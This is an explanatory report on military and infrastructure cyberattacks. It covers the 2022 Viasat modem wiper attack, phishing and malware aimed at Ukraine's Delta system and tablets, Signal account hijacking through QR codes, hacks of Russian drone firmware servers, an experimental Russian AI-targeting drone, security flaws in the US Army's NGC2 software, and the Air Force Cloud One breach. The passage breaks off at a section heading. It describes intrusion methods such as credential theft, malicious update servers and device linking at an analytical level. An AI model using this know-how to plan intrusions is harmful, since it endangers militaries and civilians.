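| When the victim notices | Usually at once | Sometimes never |
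| How it ends | The jammer stops, or the receiver moves away | The owner finds the intruder and repairs the damage |

Jamming is an everyday problem for drone crews in Ukraine, whereas well-documented hacks of military equipment are rare, and the best-known hack hit a civilian internet service. False navigation signals fall between jamming and hacking because they arrive by radio but deceive the receiver.

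### The attack on KA-SAT

KA-SAT is a satellite that provides broadband to Europe and parts of the Middle East. Each customer connects through a dish and a modem. The American company Viasat bought the satellite in April 2021, but a subsidiary of the previous owner, Eutelsat, continued to run the network on the ground.

On the evening of 23 February 2022, intruders tried to log in to the virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that administrators used to reach the control servers in Turin. The first attempts failed, but hours later the intruders found a credential that worked, according to CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*. They reached servers that showed how many modems were online, and then another that delivered software updates to them, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*. They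 used the update server to send out AcidRain, a "wiper" program that destroys data.

The wiper overwrote key data in each modem's memory, so the modem could not connect. By Viasat's account, large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network within about 45 minutes, starting at 6:15 a.m. Kyiv time on 24 February. The attack disabled 40,000 to 45,000 of the 110,000 to 120,000 modems, including most of those active in Ukraine, but the attackers did not tamper with the satellite itself.

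The attackers also tried to stop customers from reconnecting. They took over thousands of modems and used them to flood Viasat's servers with more than 100,000 requests in five minutes. When Viasat blocked the flood, they switched to keeping particular terminals offline. Mark Colaluca, Viasat's head of information security, described this part of the attack at the Black Hat security conference in August 2023. He said the attackers seemed to have specific targets, but he would not say where the targets were.

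It is still unclear how the intruders first got in. In March 2022 Viasat blamed a misconfigured VPN device. Colaluca said in 2023 that the intruders had not used a zero-day exploit or a default password, but that the company still did not know how they had gained access to the VPN and had considered whether an insider had helped. Both statements could be true if the misconfiguration let a stolen password work when it should not have, but this would not explain where the password came from. Viasat also said in 2022 that it had no evidence that the attackers had used its normal process for distributing software updates, whereas Colaluca said they had been on the server that delivered the updates.

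In either version, the modems executed destructive commands because they came from a trusted source, much as SolarWinds customers accepted an update because it had a valid signature. A zero-trust design might have prevented the intruders from moving so easily through the management network. Colaluca said that some of the attack showed a deep understanding of the network, but that "a little bit more hygiene" could probably have mitigated the less sophisticated part.

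### Wind turbines without a service link

The same modems connected 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe, with a capacity of more than 10 gigawatts, to their German manufacturer, Enercon. Enercon lost remote monitoring and maintenance, so the owners had to report faults themselves. The turbines kept generating power in automatic mode, Evwind reported, and grid operators could still limit their output, though early reports sometimes gave the impression that the hackers had shut the turbines down.

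Restoring the link took nearly eight weeks. By 19 April, Enercon had reconnected over 95% of the turbines by replacing modems or switching to the mobile phone network, according to Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*. Many of the wind farms had no backup link, and Enercon began developing a mobile one to sell to them. Colaluca said Viasat had not known that a big wind farm depended on the service. Because Viasat sells through distributors, it often does not know who its users are, which makes it hard to warn them or decide whose service to restore first.

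### Did the attack hurt Ukraine's army?

On 10 May 2022 Britain, the EU, the United States and other allies blamed Russia for the attack. The UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion* (2022) called Russian responsibility "almost certain" and said the main target was believed to be the Ukrainian military. The Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA statement condemning Russia for its cyberattacks against Ukraine* (2022) said the aim was to make the invasion easier. The timing supports this. MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022) reported that hackers had used another wiper on Ukrainian government computers a few hours before the attack.

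The military effect of the Viasat hack is disputed. In March 2022 Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, told reporters that the attack had caused "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war". Many people took this to mean that the army could not coordinate its troops. Zhora later told the journalist Zetter, for *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, that he had meant the loss of a backup. The armed forces relied mainly on land lines, which kept working.

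Some readers objected that Zhora was retreating from his earlier statement, but Zetter checked a recording of the March press conference and found that he had not mentioned the military in that answer. They also objected that land lines do not reach soldiers at the front, who would have needed satellite links or insecure mobile phones if Russia jammed their radios. This objection is stronger, but a person who had worked with the Ukrainian military told Zetter that it did not have enough Viasat equipment for the loss to have a huge impact, and that the mobile network never went down.

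Zhora's account is plausible, although he had an obvious reason to minimise the damage. The attack probably deprived some units of a useful backup but did not stop the army from coordinating its defence. Jamming did more harm in at least one documented case. The commander of Ukraine's 1st Tank Brigade told the Washington Post that his communications had been "completely paralyzed". The newspaper attributed such failures to jamming and did not mention the Viasat hack.

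### False certificates for Delta's users

Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, was an attractive target because it combines data from many sensors. In August 2022 Russian hackers set up a fake Delta website and obtained the login details of one user who tried to sign in there, which gave them limited access to Delta. In November they announced the hack on the Instagram page of the head of Ukraine's armed forces, which they had also taken over. Russian propaganda presented the Delta hack as a general failure of the software's security.

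In December the hackers emailed Delta's users from the real account of a defence ministry employee, telling them to update their digital certificates. The attached instructions led to a convincing imitation of the installation process, which put two programs on users' computers to steal documents, emails and browsing data. The trick exploited soldiers' good habit of responding to certificate warnings, since ignoring a genuine one may mean losing access to the map.

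The ministry's innovation centre, which develops Delta, reported the messages to Ukraine's computer emergency team on 17 December, according to Security Affairs, and the team published a warning the next day. A spokesperson said the centre responds to compromised accounts immediately and had stopped the attack "in the preparation stage". The Record's *Military operations software in Ukraine was hit by Russian hackers* first said that the hackers had breached Delta, then was corrected to say they had only targeted it. The correction is fair for the December attack, because no evidence has emerged that it got the hackers into Delta, but the same description would understate what happened in August, when one stolen login worked.

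### Malware on captured tablets

Ukrainian officers also use Android tablets to plan and carry out missions. In August 2023 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said that Russia's military intelligence had captured some of these tablets on the battlefield and that its hacking group Sandworm had tried to use them to get into the Ukrainian army's system for exchanging combat data. Illia Vitiuk, the SBU's head of cybersecurity, said that some hackers had moved closer to the front to get tablets, according to NPR's *Inside Russia's attempts to hack Ukrainian military operations* (2023).

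The SBU found nearly ten malware samples. Three weeks later, security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (the "Five Eyes") described a set of them in *Infamous Chisel* (2023), published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The malware copied documents, photographs, message databases and files from Ukrainian military apps about once a day, and configuration files every ten minutes. It collected location data and passwords, and every two days it searched the local network for other devices. A hidden connection let its operators control the tablet remotely.

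Infamous Chisel had to replace one of Android's own system programs, but it could not do so unless somebody installed it with high-level access to the device, according to the NCSC. Installing it that way is easier for a person holding the tablet, so the finding fits the SBU's account, although it does not rule out other methods. ITPro's *NCSC, SBU reveal overt Russian cyber campaign* reported that the malware was only moderately sophisticated and easy for investigators to find, but that Android had no automatic way to detect this kind of attack.

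One sample collected the settings of Starlink terminals, the satellite internet equipment that many Ukrainian units use. Vitiuk said the settings could help Russia work out where particular units were. He doubted this would be decisive, since Ukraine had thousands of terminals and Russia could not fire a missile at every one. A headquarters whose terminal Russia had located would still be at risk, however. Vitiuk expected Russia to combine the data with reports from drones and spies when choosing targets.

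The SBU said it had stopped the operation in its planning phase, according to The Record's *Ukraine says it thwarted attempt to breach military tablets*. But Vitiuk told NPR that the hackers may have gained information on perhaps "hundreds" of devices. If the malware was already collecting data, the hackers had evidently got beyond planning. Most likely, they stole some information from individual devices but did not get full access to the larger system. Some Ukrainian security experts complained that the government was not open enough about what Russian hackers had stolen, and its vague statements make the complaint hard to answer.

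### A second device on a soldier's Signal account

Many soldiers discuss operations on Signal, a messaging app that lets a user read the same messages on a phone and a computer. To link the computer, the user scans a QR code with the phone. In February 2025, *Signals of Trouble* (Black, 2025) described how several groups aligned with Russia were abusing this feature. Black works for Google's threat intelligence group, which tracked the fake web pages used in the attacks.

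The hackers sent soldiers fake invitations to Signal groups, or pages that imitated Kropyva, an app that Ukrainian forces use to guide artillery. Scanning the QR code on the page linked the hackers' device to the soldier's Signal account. Signal then delivered each new message to both the soldier and the hackers, so the hackers did not have to break its encryption or infect the phone. One group also collected the locations of people who visited its pages, so a visit could reveal where a soldier was even if the QR code trick failed.

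Sandworm helped Russian troops do the same with phones captured on the battlefield. If a soldier loses his phone in a retreat, Russia can read everything his colleagues write to their shared group until someone removes him, even if their own phones are secure.

Unlike Delta, a soldier's private Signal account has no administrator overseeing it, so an unfamiliar linked device will probably go unnoticed unless the soldier checks the list of linked devices. Black recommends doing so regularly. Signal has also added protections against this kind of trick. Google did not say how many accounts the hackers had linked or what they had read.

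### The servers behind Russia's drones

Both armies fly large numbers of small Chinese drones made by DJI, which bans their military use. A Russian volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front modifies the drones' firmware, or built-in software. Its version, "1001", removes DJI's height and distance limits and its no-fly zones. It also helps drones resist false GPS signals and hides them from equipment that detects DJI aircraft. Service centres install the firmware from special laptops, called terminals, which receive updates from the group's servers. The group does not put the firmware on the internet.

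In July 2025 the group announced that attackers had broken into its servers, displayed false messages on the terminals and shut the system down. It told the centres to disconnect their terminals, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. The announcement is stronger evidence than a boast by the attackers, because the group had little to gain from admitting the breach. Its claim that nobody had altered the firmware is more self-serving. The group says it checked the versions installed in the week before the attack, but no outsider has confirmed what it found.

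The scale of the disruption is also uncertain. Shakirov, in *Hackers Disrupt Russia’s Drone Weaponization Network*, calculated from the group's figures that the centres were modifying about 560 drones a day in spring 2025. At that rate, a week's pause would delay roughly 3,900 drones. However, another analyst had questioned the group's earlier totals. Russian crews could also use other modified firmware during the pause, and a later article in The Record described the disruption as brief.

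A quieter attack could have done more damage. If the attackers had replaced the firmware and gone unnoticed for two weeks, the centres might have installed the replacement on nearly 8,000 drones. Perhaps they tried and failed, or never had the access. They may also have preferred an immediate interruption to a plan that could be discovered at any time. Nobody claimed responsibility in the days after the attack, but Shakirov thought Ukrainian intelligence was a reasonable guess.

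Ukraine's military intelligence claimed an earlier attack, in February 2024, on a Russian project that makes software for drone controllers. Kyiv Post reported the agency's claim that the Russian military had lost access to its drones. According to Shakirov, users could not update their controllers, apparently because the attackers had flooded the project's servers with traffic. This disruption was much less serious than seizing drones in flight. In July 2025, pro-Ukrainian hackers said they had crippled the Russian drone maker Gaskar and that thousands of drones would not reach the front. Gaskar acknowledged "an attempted attack" but said its factories were still working, and The Record could not verify the hackers' claims.

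### Malware in drones that the enemy will capture

When a jammed drone lands intact, the other side often reprograms it and sends it back. According to dev.ua's *Russians complained that captured Ukrainian FPV drones contain computer viruses*, Russian drone operators complained in 2025 of three kinds of malware in some captured Ukrainian drones. One burned out the USB port of the computer a technician connected to the drone, and another stopped the technician from installing new software. The third and most dangerous kind stayed hidden until Russians flew the drone, then either revealed the operator's position or let Ukrainians take control.

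The evidence for this malware is weak. The claims came from Russian Telegram channels, and supporters of Ukraine spread them. *Forbes*, as reported by Euromaidan Press, presented the malware as an established Ukrainian tactic, but the claim rested on a social media video and a Reddit post about it. No laboratory has published an analysis of a sample.

Software that blocks reprogramming is plausible, since ordinary manufacturers lock their products in similar ways. Burning out a port probably requires altered electronics as well as a program. The hidden version would be the most valuable, but the evidence for it is the weakest. Even a false rumour would help Ukraine a little, because Russian technicians who believe it have to check every captured drone on a separate computer. They now have a reason to distrust anything that plugs into a USB port, as the US military did after agent.btz.

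### The drone that looked for propane tanks

Jamming has also encouraged both sides to put AI on their drones, but until recently a person still chose the target. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, June 2026) reported that crews in Ukraine flew their drones by hand and left only the last stretch of the flight to the software. UNN's *Без GPS и постоянной связи* (September 2026) described AI as helping drones navigate and recognize targets under jamming.

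On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It was a Molniya, a small winged aircraft, carrying an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer. Ukrainian investigators believe that its operators sent it towards a petrol station and that its AI was then supposed to pick out an object to hit, such as a propane tank. The drone struck a wall instead, and the debris killed the three people, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) also treat the system as experimental.

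If the investigators are right, the drone was an autonomous weapon by the US definition. The computer alone does not prove this, because Nvidia says the module has many uses, and anyone can buy one through resellers, although the company does not sell it in Russia (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). The software is better evidence. Ukraine recovered computers from unexploded drones and found the data unencrypted. Investigators could see the pictures the drones had taken on the way and could tell from the code which objects the developers had trained them to recognise. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) also reports that the recognition code was readable. Ukraine controls this evidence, but the newspaper photographed the drone and its computer, and Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the Nvidia hardware the best proof yet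 that Russia was experimenting with AI.

Reading the computer of a crashed drone breaches its confidentiality, but no publicly known case involves anyone hacking a drone with onboard AI targeting and changing what it attacked. One reason may be that such drones are still rare. A drone that needs no link during its attack also gives a distant hacker little to connect to. And a successful hack might go unrecognised, because a drone that hits the wrong building after tampering looks much like one with an ordinary targeting error. For now, the servers and laptops that load the drones' software seem a more practical target than the drones themselves.

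Russia could encrypt the data on future drones, which would slow investigators. But as with the Predator's video receivers, an enemy who captures the equipment may also get the key, unless the key is stored in well-protected hardware. Ukraine can already use what it has learned, for example by screening or moving propane tanks.

### What limited the damage in Ukraine

Backup links mattered most in the first hours of the invasion. When the KA-SAT modems failed, land lines and mobile phones kept working, and neither depended on Viasat's management network. A second satellite terminal on the same network would have failed with the first. Many of the wind farms had no backup and went weeks without a connection, but their turbines ran safely by themselves.

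Replacement equipment arrived too late for those first hours. By the end of March 2022, Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 modems to its distributors. It said a factory reset could restore the damaged ones, but sending new ones was often faster. SpaceX's first Starlink terminals reached Ukraine within days of the attack, and Starlink soon became so important to the army that Sandworm wrote malware to find the terminals. A backup that works well tends to become the main link, which then needs its own backup. Viasat also moved the service to new infrastructure. It expected the attackers to return, and by August 2023 it had seen further attempts, including some by radio.

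Ukraine protected Delta mainly by cutting off compromised users quickly and limiting what each user could see. Vitiuk told NPR that a stolen tablet or login would probably expose only the information available to its owner. Delta's staff also look for suspicious behaviour, and foreign partners test the system for flaws.

Cutting off a device's access works best when someone knows the device is missing. If a unit reports a captured tablet after two hours, administrators can block its login, and the captors lose the live map but keep whatever the tablet had stored. An infected tablet still in its owner's hands is harder to deal with. The Infamous Chisel malware began collecting files as soon as it started, so it could already have sent out much of a tablet's contents even if someone noticed it within an hour.

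A lost autonomous drone poses a similar problem. Its owners can cancel its passwords and keys within minutes, but they can't take back the trained model. If the enemy has read the model, the owners have to train a new one and load it onto every drone of that type, or keep flying drones whose targets the enemy knows.

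## The US Army's new command software and its 2025 security memo

Ukraine limits what each user of Delta can see, so a hacker with one stolen login can see only part of its data. In September 2025 an official warned that a prototype of the US Army's new command software had no such limits. The Army says it fixed most of the problems quickly. By October 2026 the Army was delivering the software to I Corps, which commands troops in the Indo-Pacific.

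### What the software does

The Army wants Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) to replace its separate systems for artillery, airspace, supply and other tasks with one shared pool of data. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose 4th Infantry Division tests NGC2, described the old systems to reporters (U.S. Army, *Next Generation Command and Control*, 2025). In the cell that keeps aircraft and artillery shells out of each other's way, each specialist has a "box" that connects to another box, and often only one person knows how to use it. Ellis wants anyone to be able to do the job from any computer.

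NGC2 has four layers, according to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026). The transport layer consists of radios and satellite links, and the infrastructure layer consists of servers and cloud storage. The data layer holds the common data pool and the AI tools that analyse it. Soldiers mostly see the application layer. By August 2026 it had more than 40 programs from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

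The division used these layers together in an artillery exercise in autumn 2025. It had trained an AI model to recognise wrecked vehicles on its firing range as tanks. A drone filmed the range and sent the video through the network to the cloud, where the model flagged a "tank". A person checked the picture, and the artillery software passed the mission to the guns. Ellis confirmed that people still looked at each target before anyone decided to fire, so NGC2 was not an autonomous weapon by the US definition, though it is the kind of command network that such a weapon would depend on.

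In July 2025 the Army awarded a team led by Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, $99.6 million for an 11-month prototype project, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025). Anduril's partners included Microsoft and the data-analysis company Palantir.

### The memo of 5 September

Less than two months later, Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, wrote an internal memo about the prototype. Chiulli was also the prototype's authorising official, the person who decides whether the Army can accept its security risk. The memo described "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance", according to Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Chiulli wanted the Army to treat the system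 as "very high risk" because an adversary might gain "persistent undetectable access" to it, according to Stone's (2025) Reuters report, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*.

One access-control deficiency was that any authorised user could open all the applications and data, whatever their security clearance or job. A well-protected system refuses any request that doesn't match the user's clearance and duties. The Army's older, separate systems limited access crudely, since someone who broke into the supply system did not automatically get into the artillery system. Pooling the data removed that barrier, and the prototype evidently had nothing to replace it.

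This conflict comes from the purpose of NGC2. In November 2025 Joe Welch, the civilian executive in charge of the effort, told reporters that Army data was "accessible now at every echelon", which he presented as progress. The Army can share data widely and still limit what each person sees, but someone has to label the data, decide who needs what, and update the rules whenever a commander gives people new jobs during a battle.

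The prototype also kept no log of what users did. Such a log records who opened or changed which file, when, and from which device. It helps defenders notice odd behaviour and investigators work out afterwards what happened, although it does not stop an intruder. The red-team tests of earlier weapons showed that logs help only if somebody reads them.

The remaining problems were in other companies' applications hosted on the platform, some of which had not gone through an Army security assessment. One application had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. The larger counts may overstate the danger, because code scanners also report minor faults and false alarms, but nobody can tell which of the more than 600 findings matter until someone has reviewed them.

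### What one stolen account could do

Suppose that hackers trick a supply sergeant into giving up a login, with a fake email like the ones Russian hackers sent to Delta's users. The sergeant's job is to order fuel and spare parts. The intruder's progress would depend heavily on the two missing safeguards:

| Stage | With access limits and logs | In the prototype Chiulli described |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in | The account opens supply records | The account opens every application and all the data |
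| Looking around | The system refuses a request for target lists and can raise an alarm | The system refuses nothing |
| Copying files | The log shows which files the account opened | Nobody has a record |
| Discovery | An analyst may notice a strange device or an unusual number of downloads | Someone has to notice by luck, or the files turn up elsewhere |
| Cleaning up | Administrators block the account and know what it exposed | Administrators block the account and must assume that it exposed everything |

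The South Korean case shows why the last row matters. A year after the theft, the defence ministry could not identify most of its stolen files, so it could not tell which plans were still safe to use. After a similar theft, the US Army would have faced the same difficulty with a whole division's data.

The flawed applications make the clean-up even harder. An intruder who gets in with the sergeant's password could use a flaw in one of them to create a second way in that would still work after the sergeant changes the password.

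Chiulli warned that any user could "access and misuse" classified information, but the published extracts do not make clear whether every user could also change it. If they could, an intruder using a sergeant's stolen login could change a target's coordinates or mark a friendly unit as hostile, and nobody could later trace the change to that account. A dishonest employee could do the same without stealing a login.

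### Three replies

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's boss, told Reuters on 3 October that many of the issues had taken only days or weeks to fix. He thought one application still had some vulnerabilities. That speed is plausible for the applications. If an analyst needs half an hour to judge each finding, two analysts could sort through 600 findings in just under four weeks, the time that had passed since the memo. Repairing the serious ones could take longer.

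Garciga's account is harder to assess for the other two deficiencies. Developers can often switch on logging quickly, but sensible access rules for a whole division usually take more work, and his remark about what was left to fix concerned only applications. He had also said in a written statement that the Army had "put mitigations in place". A mitigation can reduce a risk without removing the flaw, so *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) goes further in its headline than his statement. The Army has not published a second assessment that would show whether the flaws were fixed.

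Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot". Ellis's account partly supports this, because he said developers sometimes fixed a problem the day after a soldier raised it. However, Anduril did not say publicly what it had changed.

In mid-September, about ten days after the memo, the company's head of engineering said of NGC2 that "we are treating this as a production system", according to Breaking Defense's *Here’s how the Army is scaling its Next Gen C2 platform* (2025). Brigades from the division that were deployed in Korea, in the Middle East and on the US southern border had begun to receive equipment and logins, and some were supplying real-world data. If they were using the platform before its flaws were repaired, those flaws exposed live operations as well as training.

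Palantir said that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". That may well be true, since the flaws that Chiulli counted were in third-party applications, and the open access may have come from the way the team put its products together. Garciga also expected the Army to give Palantir's cloud service a faster form of approval the following week, which suggests that he trusted it. But Palantir's statement covers only its own product, and a secure database can still expose data if the people who set it up let every user read all of it.

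### How the Army approves software

Chiulli's memo was part of the process that leads to an authority to operate. The people responsible for a system first estimate the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do, and choose safeguards to match. Assessors test the safeguards and list the faults that remain. The authorising official then approves the system, approves it with conditions, or refuses. Deputies can prepare the decision, but only the official can make it, so that one identifiable person accepts the risk.

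The Army is willing to deny some systems authorization to operate. Eleven days before Chiulli's memo, *Denial of Authorization to Operate for Internal Controls Over Financial Reporting Systems* (U.S. Army, 2025) reissued a policy of denying it to financial systems that fail cyber audits. Refusing is presumably harder when the system is the Army's top modernisation priority and a general has already scheduled a live-fire exercise with it.

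This process suits software that rarely changes. NGC2's developers update it constantly, so the Army wants to use a "continuous" authority to operate. Under it, the official approves the developers' methods for building, scanning and monitoring the software, and new versions that pass the checks can be released without a separate decision. In April 2026 the Army was almost ready to introduce this for its applications, according to Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026). In November 2025, Welch said the Army could already bring a new capability into NGC2's approved environment in days, compared with nearly a year under the normal process.

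Faster approval speeds up both patches and bad updates, and a code scan may not catch a backdoor as well hidden as the one in SolarWinds' updates. The official therefore relies on monitoring to catch what the scans miss. A platform without logs, such as the September 2025 prototype, would be poorly suited to continuous approval.

### What later tests showed

The Army invited much tougher attacks in May 2026, during a division-wide exercise in Colorado called Ivy Mass. It used a dozen high-powered jammers and 11 cyber red-team units, whose methods included exploiting gaps in the network and spoofing Wi-Fi passwords, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army’s efforts to jam its own forces* (2026). The attackers did best when they jammed the radios only partly. The soldiers then assumed their equipment was faulty and wasted time on repairs instead of switching on the gear that detects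 jamming.

The officers who discussed the exercise with Breaking Defense mentioned jamming, spreading units out and gaps in equipment, but not what the cyber teams had broken into. The Army has good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, but it would reveal very little to an enemy by saying how many of Chiulli's findings the red teams had retested and how many remained open.

Army testers had also evaluated an exercise in January and February, about five months after the memo. According to GAO, they called NGC2's transport links resilient, although the exercise had not fully stressed them, and left a review of system vulnerabilities to future events. GAO's audit covered the programme's schedule and costs, so it does not show whether the flaws had been fixed.

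The best public evidence of improvement comes from the summer of 2026, when about 10,000 soldiers took part in a ten-day exercise in the Mojave Desert. An officer told Axios that during recent testing, monitoring tools had detected an application behaving oddly and automatically quarantined it while staff investigated. The Army also said every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review, and that Army Cyber Command had assessed NGC2's defences over the past year. If these accounts are accurate, the Army has dealt with much of the problem of unchecked applications and can see at least some of what happens on the platform.

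They reveal less about access control. Ellis said soldiers had struggled to type long passwords in moving vehicles while wearing combat gloves, so vendors redesigned the software to let soldiers log in once, with further security checks in the background. This probably makes soldiers less likely to write their passwords on the tablet. But a login establishes who the user is, and the Army still needs rules for what that user may see. If those rules are weak, the single login also helps an enemy who picks up an unlocked tablet.

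Other faults in the desert were more ordinary. DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) reports that hardware overheated and soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Some troops temporarily lost access to parts of the platform. Others were still learning to use their tablets, so they kept whiteboard maps, which also served as a backup that could not be hacked.

### From two divisions to the rest of the Army

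The final version of Congress's 2026 defence bill held back half of NGC2's funding until the Army provided more information, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*. Lawmakers also wanted the NSA to certify the system's encryption, The Washington Times (2025) reported. But encryption would not stop an attacker using a stolen account, because the system decrypts data for anyone with a valid login.

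The Army declared NGC2 "ready to scale" at the end of July 2026. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that in September the Army began giving the Texas-based corps the transport and infrastructure layers. The corps will get the data and application layers later, so it does not yet have the parts that most of Chiulli's criticisms were about. I Corps was due to receive all four layers, starting with software in October.

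That month the Army also awarded nine companies a total of $93.6 million for a year's work on applications, according to *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026). The applications will run on the data layer that Anduril, Palantir and two other companies built with the Army. Each will add code that someone has to check initially and after every update.

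The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but GAO found that it had neither a detailed schedule nor an estimate of the full cost. The commander responsible for introducing the system said in October that the timing will depend on the available money (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

### Field early, fix later?

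Army leaders think delay is the greater danger. Dan Driscoll, the secretary of the Army, said the biggest risk to national security was "not moving fast enough" (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). An Apache battalion commander said that if soldiers get "a less than perfect solution" early, they can find out what works and developers can quickly fix the rest (Bailey and Walker, *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*, 2026).

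This approach has considerable advantages. Units that wait for NGC2 have to keep using a network that the Army began introducing in 2004. Soldiers also find problems that engineers in an office would miss, such as a password that is too hard to type in a moving vehicle. Even the memo partly supports the Army's approach, because Chiulli found the flaws within two months of the award, when they were still fairly cheap to fix. Officials in many earlier weapon programmes learned of flaws much later, and some then dismissed the test results as unrealistic.

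Chiulli objected to putting capabilities before oversight. The memo described "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight or process". A clumsy menu does no lasting harm if developers fix it the next day, but if an intruder copied the target lists in September because an access rule was missing, adding the rule in October would not get them back. Without logs from September, the Army cannot rule out such a theft.

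Flaws also get harder to fix later as units come to depend on the software. By November 2025, Ellis's staff were already saying they could take fewer people to their forward command posts because NGC2 let them work from farther away. Smaller command posts are harder for an enemy to find and destroy, but a commander who has to shut NGC2 down because of a serious flaw may no longer have enough people in the right place to work without it.

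The Army could get most of the benefit of early fielding at less risk by letting soldiers try unfinished software with invented data, and connecting it to live operations and real weapons only once the access limits and logs work. The trials would be less realistic, and the division wanted real data to train its AI models. But if Garciga is right that most of the repairs took days or weeks, waiting for them would hardly have slowed the programme.

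## The breach of the US Air Force's Cloud One platform, 2026

In 2026 hackers broke into Cloud One, a US Air Force platform that runs more than a hundred applications, and reached the layer from which administrators control them. By comparison, an intruder with a stolen login to the Army's new command software could, at worst, have read everything in that one system. The Air Force has said almost nothing about the breach, so most public information about it comes from a few anonymous sources.

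### What Cloud One runs

Cloud One dates from 2017. It grew out of an Alabama data centre that supported about two dozen applications, according to *Cloud One expands in midst of Great Power Competition*, an official article by Parks from September 2024. By then the Cloud One team had moved 150 applications to the platform. It was adding 25 to 30 a year and wanted to add 100 to 150. In a 2021 memo, the service's chief information officer had ordered Air Force offices to use Cloud One when they moved software to the cloud.

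The Air Force rents Cloud One's computers from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. The Cloud One team adds shared services, such as monitoring and security controls, and helps each application's owner choose the most suitable of the four clouds. An application that runs on one cloud may not have a working copy on another.

Many of the applications handle work not directly related to weapons, such as pay, personnel files and maintenance, and one holds the medical and training records of the military's working dogs. Another application, the Theater Integrated Combat Munitions System, tracks bombs and missiles at 210 locations, including what happens to them on and off the aircraft, according to *Cloud One*, a 2023 DefenseScoop commentary by the platform's team.

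Cloud-Based Command and Control (CBC2) is closer to combat. It combines more than 750 radar feeds in a single display for the people who guard US and Canadian airspace, according to TWZ's *North American Airspace Defense Getting Cloud-Based Backbone Next Month*. The Air Force began using it in autumn 2023 to replace an older system tied to its own hardware. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force C3 Modernization Czar* reported that CBC2 also offers "machine-generated courses of action". People still decide what to do, so CBC2 is not an autonomous weapon, but it shapes what they see and the options they consider. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that by 2024 the Air Force wanted to extend it from tactical decisions to the next level of command.

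Independent testers had not finished testing CBC2 by then. They postponed an assessment in fiscal 2024 because the software was immature, according to DOT&E's *Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS)*. DOT&E also told the Air Force to update its plan for cyber tests, and expected to issue a classified report on CBC2's resistance to cyberattack in fiscal 2026.

### Two accounts of the breach

Reuters broke the story on 27 November 2026, in an article carried by The Straits Times. Staff had discovered the intrusion while upgrading the platform. The Associated Press followed a day later with a much calmer account from one anonymous source, in ABC News' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system but critical parts* (2026). The two articles mostly answer different questions:

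| Question | Reuters, in The Straits Times | Associated Press, in ABC News |
|---|---|---|
| When did the hackers get in? | No date | Early 2026 |
| When did the Air Force find out? | "Within the past month or so" | No date |
| What did they reach? | The control plane, through a software flaw | No mission-critical or classified systems |
| How serious was it? | "A big deal" | A "minor nuisance" |
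| Who were they, and what did they take? | Reuters could not establish either | No information |
| What has the government done? | Called in US Cyber Command to assess the damage | Mitigated the threat and opened a White House investigation |

The Air Force told both news organisations that it does not comment on the status of particular networks.

Only one of Reuters' five sources described the software flaw and the control plane. The disruption is better documented. Three sources said the Air Force had paused the transfer of back-office applications to Cloud One. Updates to applications already on the platform were also blocked, just as software companies were disclosing a new batch of serious flaws. Another source said some users had lost their administrator rights.

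The two accounts can both be true, because the disruption that Reuters described seems to have come from the response to the hackers rather than from anything they did. Administrators who find an intruder in the control plane have good reason to freeze changes and take back powerful accounts until they know which ones they can trust. If the hackers only looked around, an official might call the result a nuisance even though hundreds of colleagues could not install a patch.

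The claim about mission-critical systems is harder to interpret. In a 2023 commentary, the Cloud One team described the platform's applications as mission-critical and wrote that without Cloud One, troops would lack "the right munitions at the right time". The team evidently used the term loosely, since one of its main examples was an app for complaints about flight gear. Still, the AP's source must mean either that the hackers left the munitions system and CBC2 alone, or that one or both do not count as mission-critical. The first possibility would be much more reassuring.

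The claim about classified systems is easier to believe. Cloud One can host information classified up to Secret, but commercial providers keep their clouds for secret data separate from their ordinary ones, so an intruder in one does not automatically reach the other. But Taylar Rajic of CSIS said in DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026), "All intelligence is good intelligence if you're an adversary." Personnel and supply records, for example, can show which units are short of people or spare parts.

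### What a control plane gives an intruder

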